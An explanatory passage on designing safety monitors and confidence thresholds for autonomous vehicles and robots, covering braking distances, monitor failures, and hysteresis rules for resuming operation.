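The deadline for braking depends on the car's speed, its braking rate and the detector's range. A car travelling at 40 km/h needs about 10 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². If the detector's range is 40 m, the car has 30 m left, or nearly 2.7 seconds, in which to notice the problem and start braking. A driver who needs five seconds to react therefore can't take over in time. At 100 km/h, the car needs 64 m to stop, so it can't stop within the detector's range whatever threshold is chosen.

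A single confidence level can't determine every response. A dirty lens and an unfamiliar scene can both reduce confidence to 0.5, but the lens needs cleaning, while the scene may call for a lower speed. Conditions that need a particular response should keep their own thresholds alongside the merged level. Stopping immediately isn't always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that is balancing or supporting a person and may need to put down its load before it stops.

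Monitors can also fail. If one stops working and the system keeps using its last reading of 0.1, the confidence level stays high even though that monitor is no longer checking anything. Treating a missing reading as 1 is safer, but in the two-monitor rule base a perfect second reading still raises the confidence level to 0.5, so a missing monitor may need its own rule. People who know the rules may also find ways to keep the readings good while the component is wrong, so the safety case shouldn't assume all failures are accidental.

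The rules for resuming need as much care as the rules for stopping. If the system stops relying on the component when the confidence level falls below 0.95 and resumes as soon as it returns to 0.95, small fluctuations will switch it back and forth. A higher threshold for resuming, such as 0.98, prevents most of this switching. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* allows normal operation to resume only after the problem has gone and an authorized person has approved it. That suits a warehouse robot better than an aircraft on final approach, where a pilot who has taken over will usually do best to finish the landing by hand.
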